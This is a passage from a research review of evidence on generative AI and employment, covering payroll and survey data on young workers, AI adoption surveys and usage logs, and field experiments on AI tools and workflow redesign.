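Critics proposed other causes almost immediately. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in the Fortune article *‘It’s not going away’* that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, while others blamed overhiring by technology companies, remote work or the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argued that employers were hiring and firing less, which is hardest on people looking for a first job.

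The revised payroll study tests several of these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects. The figures are the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Comparing occupations with similar | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| (No adjustment) | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
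| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms or computer occupations, which is evidence against overhiring by technology firms as the main cause.

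Education matters much more, and it is hard to separate from exposure. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates. If AI replaces the knowledge people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates had other problems, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimates are better. With all three adjustments, the −8.0 estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is compatible with both no effect and the full unadjusted gap.

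Earlier trends also make it hard to attribute the decline to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed during the pandemic, with the gain peaking around mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since lost about 17 more points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level. But the relative decline averaged roughly 0.4 points a month both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The pandemic may explain the earlier decline and AI the later one, though a single cause that began before ChatGPT would also fit.

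The payroll sample may not represent the country either, because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap exceeded 20 points in both sources. In education, health and public administration, the payroll records show a gap of 7.4 points, while the survey shows exposed jobs growing 24.5 points faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of this disagreement.

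If the survey is even roughly right, occupations with similar exposure scores fared very differently across industries. An index that gives an occupation the same score in a bank and a hospital can't predict those differences.

### Denmark and the question of who adopted AI

Danish records let researchers check whether firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) chose 11 occupations with tasks that language models could speed up, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots, then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. They compared users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived, rather than comparing more and less exposed occupations.

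They found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change how many people they employed or how many young workers they hired.

Young people's employment declined in exposed Danish occupations, as it had in the United States, but the decline was no greater at firms that had adopted chatbots. A researcher with only exposure scores and employment records could easily have attributed the decline to AI.

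Humlum and Vestergaard have not ruled out every effect of AI on young workers. Firms that don't use AI might postpone hiring because they expect to use it soon, or lose business to competitors that already do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a similar point about such studies, and add that adopters may differ from other firms in ways that are hard to measure. The Danish employment records also end in December 2024, so they mostly reflect the use of chatbots rather than the AI agents that came into wide use later.

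Work was already changing. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had also taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. This was true of 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots and 17% of those whose employers had promoted them. Users were more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average. An exposure score could therefore have correctly predicted that AI would affect these jobs, even though pay and hours showed no change.

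### Job postings and evidence from other countries

Job postings respond faster than employment because a firm can stop advertising jobs long before its workforce shrinks. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analyzed hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). They found that after ChatGPT's release, postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could automate many tasks.

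Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job and fell where it could do the specialized parts, as Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise predicts. The number of exposed tasks did not determine how wages changed.

Postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection. King's College London suggests that firms there hesitate to hire people they may be unable to dismiss if AI later automates the work. If so, some of the decline reflects what employers expect AI to do, and it could reverse if they are wrong.

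In Canada, employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, which summarizes work by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada. Growth was weaker for workers under 30, as in the American records, but also for people without a bachelor's degree. Exposure scores tend to be higher for graduates' jobs, so a simple forecast of displacement would predict weaker growth among graduates instead.

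French evidence is mixed. INSEE (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's output has kept growing. Weak demand would normally reduce output too, so firms probably needed fewer workers for the same amount of work. The French Treasury concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment across the economy, partly because firms' adoption is still modest. It also notes that some companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

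AI adoption can look modest or widespread, depending on the measure. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, found that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but mainly in support functions. Those firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

Exposure seems to have predicted outcomes better on online freelance platforms, where demand for writing, translation and other work that AI can easily replace fell by 20% to 50%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Clients there often buy one task at a time, so the freelancer has no wider job to fall back on and no employer to find another use for the time saved. Scores for separate tasks should therefore work best on these platforms.

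### Redesign, slow adoption or noise

Exposure scores have had some success predicting which occupations would hire fewer young people, but there are many exceptions. In the payroll records, young workers' employment grew in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth and about 60% of those in the least exposed fifth. If the two groups contain equal numbers of occupations, predicting growth only in the least exposed group would have been right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for predicting no growth anywhere. Frank and colleagues' best single score explained only about a tenth of the variation in unemployment risk before ChatGPT.

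Disagreement between raters probably explains some of the wrong predictions for individual occupations, but it can't explain why young and older workers in the same occupation fared so differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, and with each, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%.

If slow adoption were hiding AI's effects, those effects should grow over time and be larger where people use AI more. The American gap has widened, and young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell more in the states where Claude use is highest, by about 19%. But those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have. The Danish comparison of individual workplaces is a more direct test, and it found no difference between adopters and other firms up to the end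 of 2024.

Workflow redesign could explain why young workers fared worse. A firm might give a senior analyst an AI tool and the steps that two juniors used to do, then stop hiring juniors. But payroll records list job titles, ages and pay without describing the work, so they would look the same if AI merely sped up the senior analyst's existing tasks, or if the firm had put off hiring because it was unsure what AI would soon be able to do.

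An exposed occupation that kept its jobs is just as hard to interpret. Its employers may not have adopted AI, or they may have adopted it and sold more at a lower price. They may also have replaced most of the old work with new work under the same title. Employment and wage data alone can't distinguish redesign from slow adoption in these cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not add data on which firms had adopted AI, because ADP's records do not identify the firms.

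## Records and surveys of where AI is used

Employment records don't show whether people in an exposed occupation use AI, so researchers have used surveys of workers and logs of AI chatbots to find out how closely actual use matches potential use.

### A survey of workers and their tasks

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) produced the first task-level adoption indexes. They ran four online surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, each with a nationally representative sample of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. Workers named their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks according to O\*NET. They selected the tasks they did, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

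By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI at work. Across all four surveys, adoption ranged from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer and information research scientists. The highest rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow." It exceeded 20% in four-fifths of occupations and two-fifths of tasks, but in about 60% of occupations and 97% of tasks, fewer than half of workers used AI. These shares give more weight to larger occupations and more common tasks. The true rates may be higher, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

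The exposure scores differ widely in how much of the variation in adoption they explain:

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across groups of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | |
| Eloundou and colleagues, zeta | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, beta | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | |
| Eloundou and colleagues, alpha | 5% | 7% |
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | 1% | |

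Unlike alpha, zeta includes tasks that need added software. Most of that software didn't exist in 2023, but including the raters' guesses about it made zeta a much better predictor of later use.

Occupational scores are far less accurate for individual workers. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses AI, and the occupational score zeta explains 8%. The task explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, so some people use AI for many of their tasks while others with similar work use it for few or none.

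Bick and colleagues think people learn to use AI on one task and then extend it to others. Workers who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and the number of tasks they did. When AI use on a worker's other tasks was 10 points higher, use on the task in question was 5 to 7 points higher. If learning explains these patterns, adoption will keep growing even without better AI, and some exposure scores that look too high today may turn out to be accurate later. But the survey did not record how employers organize work, so it cannot show whether two clerks with the same tasks might use AI differently because one works for a company that has rebuilt its process around AI.

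### Where exposure and use diverge

To find the largest gaps, Bick and colleagues used zeta to predict each occupation's adoption rate and compared the prediction with the survey:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
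| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers used AI much less than expected from their exposure. The economists suspect that confidential data, compliance rules and standardized procedures limit their use, and that these workers may have weaker technical skills or less to gain from working faster. Chief executives and teachers have more freedom to decide how they work. The survey did not test these explanations, and some of the gaps between exposure and use may be due to chance. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

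An employer may also use AI when the worker doesn't. A receptionist whose company has installed an AI system to answer the telephone could truthfully report never using AI, so low adoption among receptionists wouldn't mean their jobs are safe. Records from AI companies can capture some of employers' use because they include requests from other companies' software.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

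The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Automated classifiers match conversations to O\*NET tasks and label each conversation as automating or augmenting use. In March 2026 Anthropic combined these records with Eloundou and colleagues' beta scores to make a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records show enough work-related use. Automating use gets full weight and augmenting use gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

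In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's coverage was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers had no coverage because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data. Customer service representatives had the second-highest coverage, partly because Claude increasingly does their main tasks through other companies' software. In the survey, they used AI about half as much as their exposure predicted.

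The gap between 94% and 33% reflects more than slow adoption. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation, but only in augmenting ways, coverage would be 50%. The records also leave out ChatGPT and other rivals. But a task can count as covered even if most people who do it have never tried AI. Coverage also leaves out how well Claude does the work, and Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that job exposure changes when the calculation includes success rates.

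Eloundou and colleagues' scores identified most of the tasks that people don't bring to Claude. Tasks they rated as unexposed account for only 3% of observed use, and those they rated as fully exposed account for 68%. But a high score doesn't guarantee use. For example, they rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it.

In June, Anthropic (2026) reported on a survey that asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could already do on its own. Their estimates were above observed exposure but below theoretical exposure. The respondents were not typical workers, since about 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of all US workers. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. This may help explain why employment in exposed occupations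 has fallen mainly among young workers.

### Why chat logs can misclassify work

Bick and colleagues argue that chat logs misrepresent which work people do with AI. Many O\*NET tasks combine an activity with its purpose, but a conversation may show only the activity. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyze data for a paper, the matching O\*NET task is researching topics in the professor's field. A classifier that doesn't know the user's job might instead assign the conversation to a task about analyzing data to identify trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

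As a result, conversations from many occupations are grouped under tasks with generic names. Over 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data have the label "Edit written materials or documents," but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as preparing a report. The ten largest task groups account for 46% of use in Claude's data, 53% in ChatGPT's and 61% in Microsoft Copilot's, compared with 22% in the survey.

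The survey's task shares correlate weakly with those from each chatbot (0.10 to 0.34), and the chatbots' shares also correlate weakly with one another (0.08 to 0.38). A few very large categories cause most of this disagreement, and the rank correlations with the survey are higher (0.35 to 0.57). Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, because the comparison uses Claude data released in March 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks.

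Anthropic's survey provides more evidence that chat logs are a poor guide to users' occupations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management.

Even perfectly labeled chats would not measure adoption, because the number of chats about a task depends on three things:

chats = the task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

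Suppose report writing makes up 10% of work, 20% of the people who do it use AI, and each report takes one chat. Suppose also that debugging makes up 2% of work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and each bug takes ten chats. Debugging would then produce four times as many chats as report writing, although its adoption rate is only twice as high.

These problems also affect the part of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study that relied on records of Claude use. Labeling errors that favor generic writing and computing tasks could bias the result in either direction, whereas random errors would usually hide a relationship with employment rather than create one.

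### Testing whether the order of steps matters

The survey and the chat logs both treat tasks separately. Demirer and colleagues also accounted for the order of steps, to test their theory that firms save time by having AI do neighboring steps with a single check at the end. They took exposure from the human ratings in "GPTs are GPTs" and counted a step as done by AI if records showed people using Claude for it.

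O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so the economists had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence. They also used a catalog of business processes, such as procurement and order management, from the American Productivity & Quality Center. Working groups of the center's members had recorded the steps in the order people perform them. The catalog has no AI ratings, so the economists matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording and copied that task's labels. They treated steps without a match as unexposed and not AI-executed.

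| | Occupations | Business process groups |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows | 872 | 525 |
| Source of the order | Language model | Practitioners |
| Steps exposed to AI | 44% | 12% |
| Steps executed by AI | 13% | 4% |
| Average run of AI-executed steps | 1.45 | 1.16 |

In both samples, the runs were longer than when the economists shuffled the steps within each workflow 1,000 times or swapped steps between related workflows. But most runs were not chains. A single step counts as a run of one, so an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the runs had only one step, and an average of 1.16 means that at least 84% did.

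AI-executed steps might also be adjacent because similar work tends to come together. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations. In the simplest comparison, a task was 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task immediately before it was, and the same was true of the task immediately after. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when they compared tasks only within families of occupations or within groups of similar tasks. Tasks two positions away made no detectable difference in these comparisons. An effect of 4 to 6 points is substantial when only 13% of tasks are AI-executed, but the estimate depends on the task order supplied by the language model. The business processes had too few suitable steps for the same test.

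The third test used a simplified, empirical version of the fragmentation index. It counts each unbroken run of exposed steps as one potential task and each unexposed step as its own task, then divides the number of potential tasks by the number of steps. In a five-step workflow with no exposed steps, the index is 5/5, or 1. If two consecutive steps are exposed, they could form one chain, so the index falls to 4/5, or 0.8. If the two exposed steps are apart, it stays at 1. Because more exposure can also lower the index, the economists compared workflows with similar shares of exposed steps.

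Among the business processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps executed by AI. Across occupations, the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. In both samples, a higher share of exposed steps was associated with more AI execution, so this simpler measure was still informative.

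Demirer and colleagues attribute the different results to the source of the step order, which practitioners recorded in one sample and a language model inferred in the other. This explanation is plausible but fits poorly with their other evidence. They found that the model recovers known orders to a substantial degree, and they relied on its order to compare neighboring tasks. Like that comparison, the index depends only on which steps are next to each other. The estimates for occupations are also so imprecise that a modest effect could go undetected.

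A different weakness of the process data is that so few steps carry usable labels. Neighboring steps with similar wording may also match the same O\*NET task, which would give them identical labels and make the runs longer. In both samples, the record of AI use comes from one company's chatbot and has the classification problems that Bick and colleagues describe.

The labels also combine many users' conversations, so two neighboring tasks can both count as AI-executed even if nobody has used AI for both. The labels don't show whether a person checked the output between steps, which distinguishes a chain from a series of assisted steps. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causal effects. To measure the effect of task order, researchers would need to find or create workflows whose order changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

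Newer ways of using AI may produce longer chains of steps without human input. In its June report, Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The typical session that produced one with Claude Code, a tool that can work through long tasks on its own, contained a single human prompt.

### Use after a redesign

Demirer and colleagues tested only the short-run part of their theory, in which job boundaries are fixed, because they think firms have not had enough time to reorganize and retrain workers. Some companies have begun to reorganize. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, reports that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it.

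Usage data could easily miss such changes or assign them to the wrong workers. If the invoice clerk's company used AI to write the code that connects its system to its suppliers' systems, the chat logs would record a programming task. In a survey, the clerk would report no AI use for data entry, or would no longer select data entry as part of the job. A clerk at a company that had never tried AI would also report no use, but might still spend eight hours a week typing in invoices.

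## Experiments on AI tools and on reorganising around them

Experiments can separate the effect of having an AI tool from the effect of reorganizing work around it, which usage records can't do. If researchers randomly assign a tool or advice, later differences between the groups probably come from what was assigned. Most experiments on generative AI give workers a tool without changing their jobs, so they test the kind of change that exposure indices describe, in which people do the same tasks faster. A few instead vary how people work together or what their managers know about reorganizing.

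### Email, meetings and Microsoft's Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got a license. The software recorded how long people spent on email and in meetings, but the researchers could not see what anyone wrote or said.

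The average worker had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and a license cut this by 1.3 hours. Many people with a license rarely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the saving for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They put it at 3.6 hours, or 31%. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that a license turned about 36% of workers into regular users. The 3.6-hour estimate credits the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users also saved time.

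Regular users also gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time, because they dealt with email in fewer, longer blocks. The evidence that they finished documents 5% to 25% faster was weaker. Their time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot most during video meetings. Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers changed the habits they could change alone. For example, a worker can read a summary of a long email thread without asking anyone, but can't shorten a meeting alone.

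Few participants had colleagues who could change with them, since the typical worker had only one close coworker with a license. However, workers with more such coworkers behaved much the same, and the researchers infer that bigger changes take time and effort from the whole organization. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), suggests another explanation. If AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more work into them, for example by holding more brainstorming sessions. That, rather than difficulty coordinating, would explain why time in meetings stayed the same.

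Which firm people worked for explained 26% of the variation in how often they used Copilot, while their earlier patterns of email, meetings and document work explained 12%. Workers with licenses used it in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another, although all 66 firms had volunteered for an early trial. Training or management may account for the difference, but the researchers had no data on either.

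### From written code to released software

Time saved on one step may not reach the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a matched event study, which compares what happens to people after they adopt a tool with what happens to similar people over the same period. It was not an experiment, because the developers chose when to start using AI.

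Coding activity rose with each generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, but the gains shrank at each stage on the way to a release. With the latest tools, developers produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, according to Quartz (2026). Lines of code are a crude measure, since AI can write a long program where a short one would do. Even so, the gap is large, and the economists attribute it to bottlenecks in the steps people still do.

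They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose AI's contribution (A) and people's contribution (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration:

output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

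The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25.

| AI's contribution | People's contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8.4 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8.4 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%. Raising it to 8.4 times its original level, the same increase as in lines of code, adds only another five percentage points, and more code after that adds almost nothing. If the company then reorganizes testing and approval so that people complete twice as much of their part of the work, output nearly doubles.

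The comparison between developers could exaggerate the gap. A developer may start using a coding agent because they are beginning a large project, which would produce a lot of new code but no release for months, so some of the missing releases may come later. Matching removes this problem only if the developers used for comparison were also starting large projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. This matters for forecasts of programmers' jobs because growth in demand for software could offset the labor saved per program. The number of apps is a poor measure of that demand if more apps are competing for the same users' time.

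### One person with AI, or two without

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) varied both the tool and the organization of the work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as the company's early product teams usually do. Experts then graded the 550 proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

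The table compares each arrangement with one person working without AI, in standard deviations of quality. The confidence intervals come from the study's standard errors.

| Arrangement | Difference in quality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.25 | 0.01 to 0.48 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. If the company assigned such work to individuals, it could get a proposal of similar quality from half as many people. Eloundou and colleagues' halving test could miss most of this saving, because it comes from no longer needing the second worker. To catch it, the raters would have had to ask how many people the task takes.

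The evidence that AI makes a teammate redundant is weaker. A second person added 0.25 to quality without AI and 0.02 with it, an apparent fall of about 0.23. But the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.32 either way, so the fall could be due to chance.

Researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced proposals with it. Executives had said that finding time for the two departments to meet was one of the difficulties holding back innovation, so reducing the need for meetings could save more than the hours of one workshop. However, Procter & Gamble did not change anyone's job for the experiment. The proposals were also only the start of product development, and later stages may still need both kinds of specialist.

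### Advice on reorganizing a start-up

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) comes closest to testing workflow redesign itself. It argues that firms often have AI but don't know where in their production process to use it, which it calls the mapping problem. It tests this in a field experiment with 515 start-ups in the AI Founder Sprint, an online program from the business school INSEAD. The median start-up had a team of four, and slightly more than half already had customers.

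Every firm received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, along with three hours of technical training a week. The difference was in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 firms in the control group studied standard topics for start-ups, such as how to identify customers and test an idea. The 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganized around AI, with diagrams of their workflows before and after. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, describes four of these companies:

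| Company | Conventional workflow | Workflow with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | A product manager, designer, engineer and tester pass each feature along | One product manager releases features continuously |
| Ryz Labs | A team builds one prototype over several months | A founder has AI tools build three versions, then revises the best one during a call with a user |
| FazeShift | Clerks move data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites in eight steps | AI collects payments data, reconciles it and sends emails, and people handle exceptions |
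| Ranger | Staff test customers' software by hand | AI does the routine tests, so the company can grow before it raises money |

FazeShift's redesign closely resembles the one at the invoice clerk's company, but it deals with money coming in. Gamma's redesign created the new task of building tests to check whether AI's changes had improved the product.

The experiment randomized advice about reorganization, and founders decided how to use it. According to the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the workshops also encouraged founders to build AI into their products. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from features customers wanted rather than changes in how the firm worked. Other firms did reorganize. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services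 start-up that replaced a chain of dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection with a sequence of AI modules.

Treated firms reported an average of 8.8 uses of AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. The additional uses were mostly in product development, strategy and business operations. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages, according to Antoine Buteau's summary, *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*. This pattern is consistent with people finding the obvious uses on their own but needing examples to find the others.

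Founders reported these uses themselves, and those who had spent weeks hearing about AI may have been more likely to mention them. Two reviewers checked every entry and removed duplicates, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *The Mapping Problem*, from the newsletter thinkingaides, also argues that the study's category for product and strategy design mixes AI features sold to customers with AI that founders used for their own planning. The count therefore shows that firms found more uses for AI, but it only loosely measures how much they redesigned their workflows.

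Treated firms completed 12% more tasks. The increase came from internal work such as building products and financial models, while external work such as interviewing customers and pitching to investors did not change. Treated firms were also 11 percentage points more likely to acquire paying customers, an 18% increase, which implies a rise from about 61% to 72%. The advice did not help technically trained founders more than others, so a lack of technical skill probably had not been holding firms back.

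### How much weight the revenue result can bear

Treated firms earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group but completed only 12% more tasks, so they must have chosen much better tasks, or some of them must have done exceptionally well. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, which suggests that unusually successful firms account for much of the difference.

A small share of firms could account for the whole result. Suppose each group had 100 firms, 90 of which earned $1,000 each. If the other ten averaged $20,000 in the control group and $46,100 in the treated group, the treated group's total revenue would be 1.9 times the control group's, even though 90 of its firms had gained nothing. A tenth of the actual treated group is about 25 firms, few enough for luck to matter a lot. One start-up in the program went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers.

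The advice does not seem to have helped more firms start earning. thinkingaides points to a chart in the paper in which 48.1% of control firms and 46.6% of treated firms had any revenue. If those figures come from the end of the program, the treated firms' advantage came entirely from higher revenue among firms that had some. The figures would also be hard to reconcile with the gain in paying customers, unless some of those customers had signed up but not yet paid.

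Kim and colleagues had registered revenue as a secondary outcome. Their primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of the venture's progress, and survival six months after the program. They planned to cap extreme financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, which would limit the influence of one or two exceptionally successful firms but not that of a couple of dozen strong ones. The paper came out in March 2026, before the six months had passed, so higher early revenue is not yet evidence that the treated firms will last longer.

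Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This largely restates the revenue difference between the groups, because the treated firms found 2.7 more uses on average and 1.26^2.7 is about 1.9. The estimate is also valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by increasing the number of AI uses. A founder who learned from Ryz Labs to test three prototypes might earn more without adding any new use of AI.

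The experiment also did not measure the quality of what firms produced. One firm replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another used an AI agent to plan clinical trials. thinkingaides worries that a single error in such work could ruin the venture. The concern is reasonable, because *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others within the same workflow. Ten weeks may be too short for a start-up to discover such errors.

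### Fewer dollars, the same hiring plans

Treated firms wanted 39.5% less outside investment than control firms, a reduction of about $220,000, but their demand for labor did not change. Nielsen concludes that AI caused no job losses and that the same staff accomplished more. The measure can't support that conclusion because Kim and colleagues defined labor demand as the distinct skill sets that a venture expected to advertise for. It recorded plans rather than the number of people on the payroll, and a firm that wanted one engineer could give the same answer as a firm that wanted five.

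Although the treated firms' hiring plans were unchanged, they might hire more people once they have more customers to serve. If they keep growing faster but still hire no more people than the control firms, they will need less labor for each dollar of revenue. Start-ups often spend much of their investment on salaries, so firms that seek less money may end up with smaller teams, and *AI-Native Firms* does find that start-ups built around AI are 25% smaller than comparable ones. But founders who sought less money may instead have cut their budgets for contractors, software or advertising.

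The experiment also can't show whether treated start-ups won customers from older competitors that then cut jobs.

### Exposure scores and the experimental evidence

Random assignment gave the treated and control start-ups a similar mix of work on average, so a forecast based on exposure scores would have predicted the same effects for both groups. That forecast would have been wrong about tasks completed and customers gained, and probably about revenue. This evidence is stronger than the historical cases because both groups had the same tools at the same time and nobody chose the example after seeing the outcome.

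The indices can fairly be defended on the grounds that nobody uses them to forecast a start-up's revenue. Hiring is much closer to what governments want to predict, and the two groups did not differ in hiring, so a forecast that ignored reorganization would so far have done no worse at predicting it. However, a survey of hiring plans at firms with about four people would probably miss a modest change in demand for any one occupation.

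The Copilot trial is more favorable to the indices in another way. Raters would expect language models to speed up email because the models can summarize and draft text, and in the trial Copilot did speed it up. Eloundou and colleagues' raters found meetings hard to judge, and the time people spent in meetings did not change. Scores for tasks people do alone may therefore be reasonable guides to early time savings within existing jobs, even if they are little help in predicting how a firm will use the time saved.

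None of these studies followed employment in an occupation, and the strongest evidence on reorganization comes from firms with little to reorganize. A team of four, for example, has no accounts department. If its founders use AI for bookkeeping from the start, they avoid creating a bookkeeping job, but the firm's records show no job loss.

Established firms may find the same advice harder to follow. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that adopting AI brought American manufacturers losses at first and growth later, with stronger growth among firms that had adopted it before 2017. Older firms had the largest early losses, and MIT Sloan reports that they struggled to keep up management practices such as monitoring production targets. If office work follows the same pattern, start-ups may gain from redesign sooner than established firms.

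## Job advertisements, staff records and company reports

When an established employer reorganizes its work, it usually has to change the jobs it advertises. Unlike a payroll record, an advertisement lists what the employer wants the worker to do, so researchers can use advertisements to see whether employers are hiring for different jobs or have changed what similar jobs involve.

### A different mix of jobs or different work in the same jobs

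In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) scored a sample of about 9.4 million US job advertisements posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model listed the tasks in each advertisement, and another applied Eloundou and colleagues' halving test to them. An occupation's usual beta score is fixed, but this version could change when employers changed their advertisements.

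The researchers grouped advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. If w is a group's share of all advertisements, E is its average exposure, 0 stands for 2021 and t for a later quarter, the change in average exposure has three parts:

change = Σ(w_t − w_0)E_0 + Σw_0(E_t − E_0) + Σ(w_t − w_0)(E_t − E_0)

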